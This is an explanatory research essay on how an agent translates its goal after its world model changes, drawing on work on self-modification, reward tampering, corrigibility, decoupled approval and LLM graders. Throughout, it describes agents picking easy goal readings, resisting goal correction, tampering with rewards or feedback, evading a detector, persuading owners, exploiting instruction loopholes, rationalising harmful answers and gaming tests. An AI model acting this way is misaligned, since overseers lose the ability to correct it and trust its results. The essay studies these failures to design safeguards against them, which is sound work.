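In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment contains a hidden variable s that is either true or false. The agent's sensor normally shows s, but the agent can override it and make it show anything. Before the agent has learned any model, its designers give it the goal of matching its action to "the environment variable that is observed" at the next step. The agent experiments and finds that whenever it releases the override, the sensor returns to its earlier value. Something other than the sensor must be storing that value, so the learned model contains s as a separate variable. The program then takes the designers' phrase to mean s. The agent can predict s three times in four and guesses the rest of the time, so it scores 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. It would score 0.5 with the override left on, so it leaves the sensor alone.

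Hibbard uses the example to show that such an agent won't deceive itself, but it also shows what a fixed procedure prevents. An agent that could choose how to interpret the phrase would take it to mean the sensor's display. It could then make the display match its action every time and score 1.

A procedure that accepts any model also accepts mistaken ones. Hibbard imagines an agent that models a pistol as a hair dryer and shoots itself while trying to dry its hair. The agent should therefore recompute its utility function as its model improves, but Hibbard points out that it may not want to. The updates are built into its design, not chosen to increase its utility, so its current function may favor deleting them. Suppose an agent currently reads its goal as "A lit" and expects an update to change this to "B lit". Without the update it gets 9. With the update it will light only B, which its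 current reading values at 0 − 3 = −3, so it would give up almost 12 to prevent the update.

The designers could instead score each future using the model the agent will have by then, replacing λ(h_m) with λ(h). The agent would have no reason to delete the updates, because the score already includes them. But it would gain by steering what it learns, for instance by putting the sensor near lamp A. The weighted family of models avoids both problems, but only for models in the family.

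### Why the old goal cannot hold an agent to the rule

The general argument that an agent will protect its goal does not carry over directly to a translation rule. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) traces that argument to Omohundro, who held that an intelligent system will try to preserve its goal because the goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system share it. The agent in this argument compares possible futures by its present goal, but in an ontological crisis those futures are states of the new model, to which the old utility function assigns no values.

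The agent has to assume a reading of the goal to get numbers. The table shows how adopting each of three readings of the lamp goal scores under all three.

| Reading used to judge | Adopt "A lit" and light A | Adopt "B lit" and light B | Adopt "both lit" and light both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lit | 9 | −3 | 6 |
| B lit | −1 | 7 | 6 |
| Both lit | −1 | −3 | 6 |

Each reading comes first in its own ranking, so an agent that already held one would defend it, but the table doesn't help an agent that has yet to choose.

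Asking the agent to choose a translation rule before the crisis doesn't help either. While it believes there is only one lamp, it can't represent a future with a second lamp, so the choice of rule makes no difference to its plans. It is indifferent between a careful rule and a careless one, and would delete either to save a little memory.

The motive to keep the rule therefore has to come from something other than the old utility function. The designers could add a penalty for editing the rule, defined over the agent's own program so that it survives a change of world model. Everitt and colleagues note that a penalty for all self-modification would also discourage useful changes, such as faster code, and that exempting only those may be hard. Hibbard would leave direct edits to the program out of the agent's possible actions. But the agent could still build a second agent to do the editing,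 and Hibbard thinks such indirect routes are too subtle to filter out, so the designers also have to remove the agent's motive to edit the rule. *Corrigibility Transformation* addresses a similar loophole by defining a recursively corrigible goal, which accepts updates and gives the agent no incentive to create other agents whose goals don't accept them.

### What the proofs about goal preservation cover

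Hibbard proves that, under certain conditions, an agent that can rewrite itself will choose not to. At each step, the agent picks an action and the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that it will follow next. The conditions are that the agent can calculate the consequences exactly, that the environment affects it only through its observations, and that it switches policies only for a strict improvement. Such an agent never switches because, if another policy did strictly better after some history, the best policy would already do the same thing there.

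The proof that the agent will preserve its utility function does not cover improvements to its world model. As Hibbard explains, an agent can't judge a more accurate model by making forecasts with its present one, so it has to test models against past observations. Revising the model is therefore part of the agent's design, not an action it chooses to increase utility.

Everitt and colleagues compare three ways in which an agent might evaluate a change to itself:

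| Type of agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it expects to follow | What the theorems show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at the time | Its present one, though the result also holds for its future one | It is optimal to adopt a utility function that gives everything the top score |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | It is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself by accident |
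| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will have at the time | Any policy it switches to will act optimally by its original utility function |

They illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a program and finds a command that sets the agent's utility to 1 whatever happens. The hedonistic agent types the command. The realistic agent does not, because its future self would then stop trying to win. This result improves on Hibbard's because it holds even if the agent chooses arbitrarily between equally good policies. However, the realistic agent might still tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

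Interpretation shopping is hedonistic, since the agent scores each reading of its goal by that reading's own standard. The theorem's remedy is to score the future by the present utility function, but an agent in an ontological crisis lacks one. The utility functions in these proofs apply to histories of actions and observations, which remain meaningful whatever the agent comes to believe about the world behind them, so the results no longer hold after a change of world model if the goal refers to states of the old one.

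The designers can restore the guarantee by building the translation into a utility function over histories, as the weighted family does. A realistic agent would then protect the whole table of translations, including its mistakes, because any other table leads to worse decisions when judged by the current one.

The guarantee also depends on nearly perfect planning. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies agents that may choose an action whose value is up to ε below the best. Most such agents discount the future, so utility one step later counts only γ times as much, where γ is below 1. A loss that begins t − 1 steps ahead is therefore weighted by γᵗ⁻¹, and the agent may accept a modification that will eventually lose it as much as ε/γᵗ⁻¹. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the worst-case loss grows from 0.01 at the first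 step to 10, which is everything the agent could attain, by step 67. Such an agent could discard a translation rule that it won't need for a long time, because the discounted loss is negligible.

Inaccurate beliefs are less dangerous in this respect. If the agent plans perfectly but its beliefs are wrong by up to 0.01, the worst-case loss is about 1.65 and does not grow with time. But these are errors in predicting observations, and the analysis does not cover a discovery that leaves the goal without a meaning.

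### Evidence from medical trials

Medical research offers some evidence about commitment, because a researcher who picks the main outcome after seeing the data is in much the same position as an agent that picks a reading after seeing its value. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 per cent) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication, which required researchers to declare their outcomes in advance. In 12 of the later trials, some other cardiovascular measure improved significantly, so without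 registration nearly half might have had a success to report. But Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the decline, and the comparison cannot separate its effect from anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary care had improved, which makes a new treatment's benefit harder to detect, and the institute had become more involved in designing trials. About half of the earlier trials measured things like blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, while most of the later ones counted deaths, heart attacks and other events. Very large trials also often fail to find a benefit. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) found that only 33 of 120 mega-trials significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

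### Unforeseen models and locked-in mistakes

A commitment made in advance can only use what the designers knew at the time. A table of translations fails outside the family of models it covers. A general procedure covers more models, but the designers can't inspect its results for models that nobody has thought of yet.

Commitment can even keep the agent from finding a better model. Everitt and colleagues note that exploration usually lowers expected utility by the agent's present estimate, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring. In the lamp example, it might never try the switches separately and so never discover the second lamp. They add that a realistic agent will resist if its designers try to correct a wrongly specified utility function.

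Hibbard considers a badly outdated goal a bigger risk than a changing one, and asks whether we would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. Hibbard's agent therefore relearns human values periodically. In between, it scores every future by the values people hold now, so it gains nothing by making people easier to please. The proof that agents keep their goals does not cover this relearning, because it assumes that an agent changes its utility function only when the present function recommends it.

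Allowing people to correct the goal gives the agent a way to steer it again. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* concludes that a learning process which people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". Suppose the rule has returned "both lit", worth 6, and the owner can change this to "A lit", worth 9. The agent gains 3 if it can persuade the owner that lamp B is too much trouble. Sealing the goal in an envelope before the agent exists would prevent this, but it would also prevent people from correcting the goal.

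### The case for allowing correction

Part of the answer is to ensure that the agent gains nothing from being corrected. To test whether a goal rewards tampering, *Corrigibility Transformation* checks whether the agent's best actions would change if the value after an update were capped at the value of keeping the old goal. In the example, a cap of 6 on "A lit" removes the gain of 3. Hibbard's related safeguard gives the agent no credit if people later rate the results of its actions more highly than people would have before it acted. A cap doesn't help when an agent that already has "A lit" resists a change to "B lit". That case needs the reward scheme in *Corrigibility Transformation*, which leaves the agent nothing to gain by rejecting an update.

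None of this guarantees that the owner will decide well, since an agent can mislead someone without meaning to. Whether correction is still worth allowing depends on how often it helps. Let e be the probability that the fixed rule returns a wrong reading, c the probability that people notice and correct it, and x the probability that the agent leads them to abandon a right one. If all errors are equally bad, allowing correction reduces the number of errors when

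(1 − e)x < ec.

Suppose people catch half of the wrong readings. If the rule is wrong 20 per cent of the time, correction is worthwhile as long as the agent misleads people in fewer than 12.5 per cent of the cases where the rule is right. If the rule is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, that limit falls to about 1 per cent.

The argument for accepting a riggable process is therefore strongest when the designers have least reason to trust their rule, which is likely when the new model is unlike any they tested. Tětek and colleagues' results also support this argument, because their analysis assumes that nobody can correct the agent, and without correction a small flaw in its planning can grow until the goal is lost entirely. For a longer corridor, the designers can check the translation beforehand, so letting anyone revise it later would gain little.

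*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* suggests looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and modify. For example, designers could lock the translations for the family of models they have tested and allow correction only outside it. They must then also fix the boundary of the family in advance, because otherwise an agent that expects to persuade its owner would have a reason to describe an ordinary corridor as something new.

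## Separating the interpreter from the optimiser

Even when the rule is fixed in advance, some part of the agent has to apply it. If the planner does, it also makes every judgement the rule leaves open, and it would benefit from a reading that is easy to satisfy. The alternative is to divide the work between an interpreter, which receives the old goal and both world models and outputs a reading, and an optimiser, which receives that reading and plans how to satisfy it. Nothing passes back from the optimiser to the interpreter. In the lamp example, the interpreter might output "both lit", and the optimiser would find that its best plan is worth 6. It could not have the reading replaced with one worth 9.

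Research on reward tampering analyses how an agent's actions can influence the source of its reward and how to prevent this. It concerns reward functions, not translations, so applying it to an interpreter is an extrapolation.

### What the interpreter can work out for itself

Withholding the optimiser's estimates does not make the interpreter blind. The attainable value of a candidate translation φ is

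V(φ) = max over plans π of E[U(φ(s)) − cost(π)],

where s is the state that the plan reaches. An interpreter that holds the goal U and the new model's dynamics has everything it needs to compute this. For the lamps, the calculation takes a few subtractions. In a large model the exact maximum may be out of reach, but a shopper needs only a rough ranking.

Withholding the costs is of limited help, because an interpreter biased towards easy goals can still choose "at least one lit", which is at least as easy as the other readings whatever the costs.

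The designers could withhold the goal instead. The interpreter would then match the two models, and a mechanical step would combine the match with the utility function. But an interpreter biased towards easy goals could still guess the goal. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be "lamp on" or "lamp off", the lamps are equally likely to start both dark or both lit, and switching a lamp off subtracts as much as switching it on. The table's columns show four ways to define the old "on" state, with every other state counting as "off".

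| Goal and starting state | "On" means A is lit | "On" means B is lit | "On" means at least one is lit | "On" means both are lit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on, both start dark | 9 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Lamp on, both start lit | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Lamp off, both start dark | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Lamp off, both start lit | 9 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Average | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.75 | 8.75 |

An interpreter that knows neither the goal nor the starting state can compare only averages, and it still prefers lamp A because A is easier to switch in both directions. If it also doesn't know which lamp has the lower cost, A and B both average 9, still slightly better than the worst choice's 8.75. Each piece of missing information reduces what the interpreter can gain from its choice. The gap between the best and worst choices is up to 3 when it knows the goal, the starting state and the costs, 1 when it knows only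 the costs, and 0.25 when it knows none of them.

The other remedy is to use an interpreter with no stake in the result. Giving the costs, the goal and the starting state to a program that minimises de Blanc's divergence would not change its answer, because none of them appears in its objective. This remedy is also the only option when the interpreter needs that information for a good reason, such as using how easy a goal is to achieve as evidence of what the owner meant.

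Restricting information can also make judgements worse. Singh (2026), in *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, tested language models that judged which of two answers people had preferred. In one set-up, a first call to the model wrote down the evidence about both answers, and a second call chose between them using only that record. Agreement with people was lower than when a single call listed the evidence with the answers still in view, falling from 76.0 to 71.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 75.6 to 70.0 per cent for GPT-5. The verdict also changed more often when the answers swapped places. The second call could not recover anything the record had left out, though the experiment doesn't separate this from the other effects of splitting the task. An interpreter that sees only a summary of the new model could likewise miss the right correspondence if the summary leaves out relevant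 details.

Physicists have long used a barrier of this kind, called blind analysis. They choose how to select and correct their data while the final number stays hidden, often behind a secret offset. Fermilab's Muon g−2 experiment measures the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. Two people outside the collaboration set the frequency of a clock and kept its exact value secret until the analysts had finished. The analysts could check that their methods agreed, but they couldn't tell which choices would bring the result closer to a prediction. This works because nobody can calculate the offset from the data, whereas an interpreter that has both the goal and the dynamics can calculate whatever the designers try to hide.

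### Training the two processes together

Even if nothing passes between the processes while they run, training can connect them. Suppose the designers train both on the optimiser's final score. An interpreter that returns "A lit" and "both lit" equally often will receive a score of 9 after the first and 6 after the second, so training will make "A lit" more frequent, even if the interpreter never estimates how easy either goal is.

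In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) produced this effect with a language model that turned vague goals into precise ones. The model, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, read a programming task in ordinary language, wrote test cases for it, and then wrote code to pass them. The researchers rewarded the model for writing valid, correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole task, and then for writing code that passed them.

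Under ordinary reinforcement learning, which credits an action with the rewards that follow it, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The alternative, MONA, used the same rewards but trained each step only on its own reward, so the step that wrote the tests got no extra reward for making them easy. The measured reward was lower under MONA, but the code was better.

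Keeping the second stage fixed is not enough to separate the two stages. When the researchers based approval of the first step on what a frozen copy of the second achieved, the model learned to exploit that copy. The interpreter's reward must therefore depend on something other than the optimiser's success, such as structural fit or the judgement of people who have not seen the resulting plans.

Two processes may also share parameters, as when one language model plays both roles in separate calls. Training the model as an optimiser can then affect its interpretations. Work on language models that grade other models gives some reason for concern. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such graders, reports that they favour answers from their own model family even under fully objective criteria, and accept wrong answers at rates of up to 50 per cent. A grader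 may share a preference with the system it grades without the two exchanging messages.

### When tampering with the goal pays

An optimiser that receives a reading may still try to replace it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses causal influence diagrams to identify when an agent has a reason to do this. In these diagrams, arrows show causal influence between decisions, rewards and other variables. Changing a variable can be a means to more reward only if the variable lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. Such a path doesn't prove that tampering would increase reward, since the effect along it may be zero.

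In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent's first action, A₁, can alter Θ₂, the reward function in force at the second step. Θ₂ helps determine the reward R₂, so there is a path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂. If the reward function is the interpreter's reading, an agent that starts with the reading "B lit" can raise its attainable value from 7 to 9 by overwriting it with "A lit".

Current-reward-function optimisation removes this path. The agent scores all future states with the function it has when it chooses its action. Under "B lit", a plan that lights only lamp A scores −1, so replacing the reading no longer looks like an improvement.

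The future reward function still matters indirectly, because it affects the agent's later actions, which in turn affect states that the present function scores. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to preserve its present function, like the "realistic" agents in the earlier work on self-modification. If the agent instead plans as if it will always keep its present function, it has no reason to preserve or change it.

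Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward is

Θ_diamond × (number of diamonds) + Θ_rock × (number of rocks).

Each Θ is set to +1 or −1, and the agent can flip it by standing on a particular square. The designers want diamonds, but the initial settings reward rocks. Visiting the user changes the settings to the intended ones.

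| How the agent plans | What it does about the settings | What it gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will observe | Sets both to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its present function and plans for changes to it | Avoids the user and the settings | Rocks |
| Uses its present function and ignores future changes | Leaves the settings alone but doesn't avoid the user | Diamonds |
| Tries to learn the intended function | Visits the user as soon as possible | Diamonds |

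The third agent suits a fallible interpreter because it doesn't resist when people replace a bad reading. The second protects a good reading from accidents, but it protects a bad one just as firmly. The fourth is uninfluenceable, and its success depends on knowing that it can trust the user.

These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Current-reward-function optimisation also can't help an agent in an ontological crisis until the interpreter has translated the reward function into the new world model.

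The part of this work closest to translation concerns reward functions that take the agent's beliefs as input. Suppose the function multiplies the first number in the agent's belief by 10. The old model represents 90 per cent confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), which gives a reward of 9. A new model might list the states in the opposite order, so the same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9) and the reward falls to 1. The agent would then prefer state 2, although nothing in the world has changed.

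An agent that anticipates changes to its model may try to prevent them. Everitt and colleagues note that it could instead ensure that its reward function changes to match the new model, but they give no method for choosing the matching function. Choosing it is the translation problem, and an optimiser that solves this problem for itself is also acting as the interpreter. An agent that ignores future changes to its model has no reason to prevent them, so a separate interpreter could do the translation.

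### Feedback the agent can corrupt

An interpreter may learn from feedback, such as a reviewer's ratings of different readings, and the agent may be able to alter the ratings. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by separating the action an agent takes from the action it gets feedback on. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, requests approval for the other, and learns only from the response to that request.

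Suppose an agent is equally likely to work, which deserves a rating of 1, or to press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 5 to the next rating. If the agent asks about the action it has just taken, pressing the button receives 5 and working receives 1, so it learns to press. With decoupling, the button adds 5 to half of the ratings for each action. Working then receives 1 + 2.5 = 3.5 on average and pressing receives 0 + 2.5 = 2.5, so the agent learns to work.

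The general proof uses policy gradients, a method that changes the probability of each action k in proportion to its rating. If tampering adds a quantity c to the rating, its contribution to the average change is

E[c] × E[∇ log π(k)],

where π(k) is the probability of asking about k. The two factors separate because the agent draws its two actions independently. The second factor is always zero, because the probabilities must continue to add up to 1.

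The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating. Decoupling an interpreter would mean asking reviewers about a reading drawn independently of the one the optimiser is pursuing. That would cancel the effect of a trick that raised every rating equally, but not of one that raised only the rating of "A lit".

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collected apples. The distance between two blocks encoded the agent's feedback, so the agent could change its feedback by moving the blocks. The table gives results for the main task.

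| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of an independently drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the blocks could not affect | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval, which accounts for an action's long-term effects, so the agent didn't need to plan for future ratings. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the level of the agent that had nothing to gain from tampering. The detector had worked well on an agent that had not trained against it, but the agent that had trained against it evaded it by moving each block a little at a time. Adding a detector to an interpreter that the optimiser can influence may fail in the same way.

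*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises decoupled approval and current-reward-function optimisation. The paper calls part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and its desired state is hard to specify. The agent ignores any benefit from changing the delicate part by scoring its actions as if that part would develop as it would under some default action.

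In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 and the short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on the short path. A standard agent pushes the person into a river. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate, the agent scores pushing as though the person would still be in the way, so it takes the long path. It will still take the short path if the person falls into the river by accident.

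For translation, the delicate part would be the interpreter and its evidence. Suppose the default reading is "B lit" and tampering would lower the agent's score by 1.5. Even if tampering would really change the reading to "A lit", the agent would value tampering at 7 − 1.5 = 5.5. It would leave the interpreter alone, because it values that at 7.

Removing the motive to interfere does not prevent accidents. The delicate part must also be stable, meaning that actions not intended to change it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a simulated recommendation system where users become more interested in whatever they see. Treating the users' preferences as delicate slowed their drift but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. An optimiser tidying the room could likewise throw away the old lamp's mounting and destroy the interpreter's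 evidence without intending to affect the reading.

### Language models that reinterpret their instructions

When a language model both interprets an instruction and acts on it, the two processes are not separated. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gives such models a test close to the blindness test. It uses rules of the form "A and B or C", which can mean either "(A and B) or C" or "A and (B or C)". If only C is true, the rule applies under the first reading but not under the second. The rule determines a tax rate in one scenario and points in a card game in another. Each case appears twice, with the payoffs swapped between the two versions, so a model that always reads the rule the same way would get the better payoff half the time.

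Several models did better than that, so their interpretation depended on the payoff. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so most in the card game, though far from every time. The tax results are harder to interpret because many models also predicted that the government would want the client to pay less. In another test, a user asked for "some" of the agent's possessions. Llama 3.1 70B handed over exactly one in 318 of 480 trials, although it answered correctly when the researchers asked whether the user wanted more than one.

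The prompts told the models to keep or earn as much as possible, so the experiment shows that, given such a goal, they could choose the readings that served it. These models are now old, and some others in the study, including reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek R1, mostly did not exploit the ambiguities.

Training can produce a similar effect without an explicit instruction to maximise anything. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) used reinforcement learning to give Llama 3 8B a tendency, then put principles opposing that tendency in the prompt. In one of five settings, training rewarded compliance with harmful requests, and the principles asked the model to consider the risks and avoid harm. In each of the other four, training rewarded a preference for safe options, risky options, immediate payoffs or delayed payoffs, and the principles asked for the opposite.

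Each setting had between 230 and 238 training examples and about 60 test examples. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every training example, and the researchers used the best as an example of what to do and the worst as an example of what to avoid. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then rated the reasoning on the test examples from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). Motivated reasoning here means arguing towards a conclusion the model already favours.

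In all five settings, the models followed the principles less as training continued, and the judge rated their reasoning as more motivated. One model justified writing a racist essay by arguing that it would anger people and so lead to social change. The effect appeared whether training favoured safe choices or risky ones, so it was not specific to harmful behaviour.

To check the judge, one researcher rated 50 responses from one setting. The two ratings matched exactly in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. The main prompts for the safe, risky, immediate and delayed settings asked the model for its preferred answer before it worked through the principles, which may have encouraged rationalisation. When the prompt simply told the model to follow the principles, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly.

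Teaching the principles beforehand does not necessarily help. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to follow a constitution that included rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Halfway through this second stage, the constitution-trained models gave harmful answers to 60 per cent of new such requests, compared with 82 per cent for the original model at the same point with only the second stage of training. By the end, the rates were about equal.

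The models' justifications differed. Before 92 per cent of their harmful answers, the constitution-trained models reasoned that their rules did not apply, for instance because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did so before 34 per cent of its harmful answers, and often treated the request as an ordinary optimisation problem. Explaining the reasons behind the rules made little difference, and reminding the models of their constitution did not restore their refusals. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that such training may have contributed to recent incidents, including one in which a Claude model kept attacking real targets while arguing that they were simulated.

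In both studies, training changed the model's actions, and its reading of the rules changed with them. Neither study tested a separate interpreter, but they suggest that an instruction to interpret goals fairly is a weak substitute for one, since the model can reinterpret that instruction too. A separate interpreter would need parameters that the optimiser's training does not change.

### Judges that commit before they look

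Work on automated graders tests separation more directly. A language model that grades an answer while reading it may adopt the answer's mistakes. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, studied a defence in which the judge solves the task first, records its solution, and accepts a candidate answer only if it matches. The judge still sees the candidate during the comparison, but already having its own answer protects it.

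Gozel had one model write 96 programs for each task over twelve rounds, using the two highest-scoring programs in each round to guide the next. Half of the score came from tests that the search could see and half from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8. Separate hidden tests measured whether the programs worked. One task was to merge overlapping or touching ranges of numbers. With an ordinary judge, 90 of the 96 programs in one run and 93 in the other scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. The judge quoted the faulty line, which merged ranges that do not touch, as a reason for a perfect score. When the judge had to commit first, neither run produced any such programs.

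When the agent proposes a reading, an interpreter could use the same method, first deriving its own reading from the models and the record before comparing the two. The commitment must also be protected from later revision. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) found that when a model revised a hand-written checklist without supervision, it added requirements, and the share of correct work that passed fell from 97 to 6 per cent.

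Fixed criteria can still leave a choice open. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gives the example of two travel plans, one with more options and the other more concise. The first wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under one weighting of the criteria and loses by the same margin under another. The study found that language models often supply the missing weighting without stating it in their output. In such cases, the interpreter should report a tie, so that the tie-breaking rule decides and the designers can see that it did.

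*CriticGen* (2026) writes criteria after reading the answer it will grade, and found them more relevant than criteria written from the question alone. An interpreter may similarly need to study the new model before it can tell which differences matter. It can do this without seeing the optimiser's plans, as long as it has no stake in how easy those plans turn out to be.

### A wrong reading under a strong optimiser

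Separation affects which interpretation the agent adopts, but not how hard the optimiser pursues it. Suppose the lamps have dimmers and the owner wants light to read by. Up to a brightness of 10, more light has always been better, and nobody has tried anything brighter. The interpreter chooses "as much light as possible", which fits the whole record. But above 10, glare reduces the benefit, so a brightness of b is worth 20 − b to the owner.

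| Brightness the optimiser can reach | Score under the chosen reading | Benefit to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 5 |
| 30 | 30 | −10 |

The interpreter's reading of the goal became harmful only when the optimiser grew strong enough to reach states that the record didn't cover. This happened even though the interpreter didn't choose the reading for its high score and the optimiser didn't tamper with anything.

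Gozel's second task shows this happening to a committed judge. The task was to read durations written as text, and the judge's own solution wrongly accepted some malformed inputs. Committing first increased the number of programs that scored well but failed the hidden tests, from 37 and 41 in the two ordinary runs to 50 and 75. In one of the committed runs, the search converged on the judge's mistake, and the final programs scored 0.99 but passed 66.7 per cent of the hidden tests, exactly the same as the judge's solution.

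*MetaRubric* (2026) found a similar divergence when a language model trained on medical questions with another model as its judge. The training reward rose while a panel of three stronger judges found that the answers met the criteria less well. The training judge sometimes gave credit for information that the answers did not contain. Even a sound criterion can fail if the optimiser finds a way to satisfy it without doing the task. In the programming experiment, Farquhar and colleagues note that the model could pass any set of tests by writing code that recognises each one and returns the expected answer. Training each step separately does not prevent this, because the model can do it entirely within the second step.

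Designers can look for the divergence by scoring the agent against a second standard that plays no part in its training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps with a stronger judge from a different model family. A more generous judge will give higher scores throughout, but generosity alone cannot make one judge's scores rise while the other's fall. For a translated goal, the second standard could be another interpreter's reading or the owner's opinion of the results. But two interpreters that learned from the same record may share a mistake, and then their scores will rise together.

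Designers can also test the interpreter beforehand. Gozel asked each judge to solve the tasks itself and scored its solutions against the hidden tests, for a total of less than 20 pence. The scores predicted where committing first would help. Price was a poor guide, since a smaller judge solved the range-merging task in all three attempts and the more expensive one solved it in only one. Designers could similarly test an interpreter on invented pairs of models whose correct correspondence they already know, such as corridors of different lengths. But they would have no such answers for the states where the real readings disagree, because the record does not cover those states.
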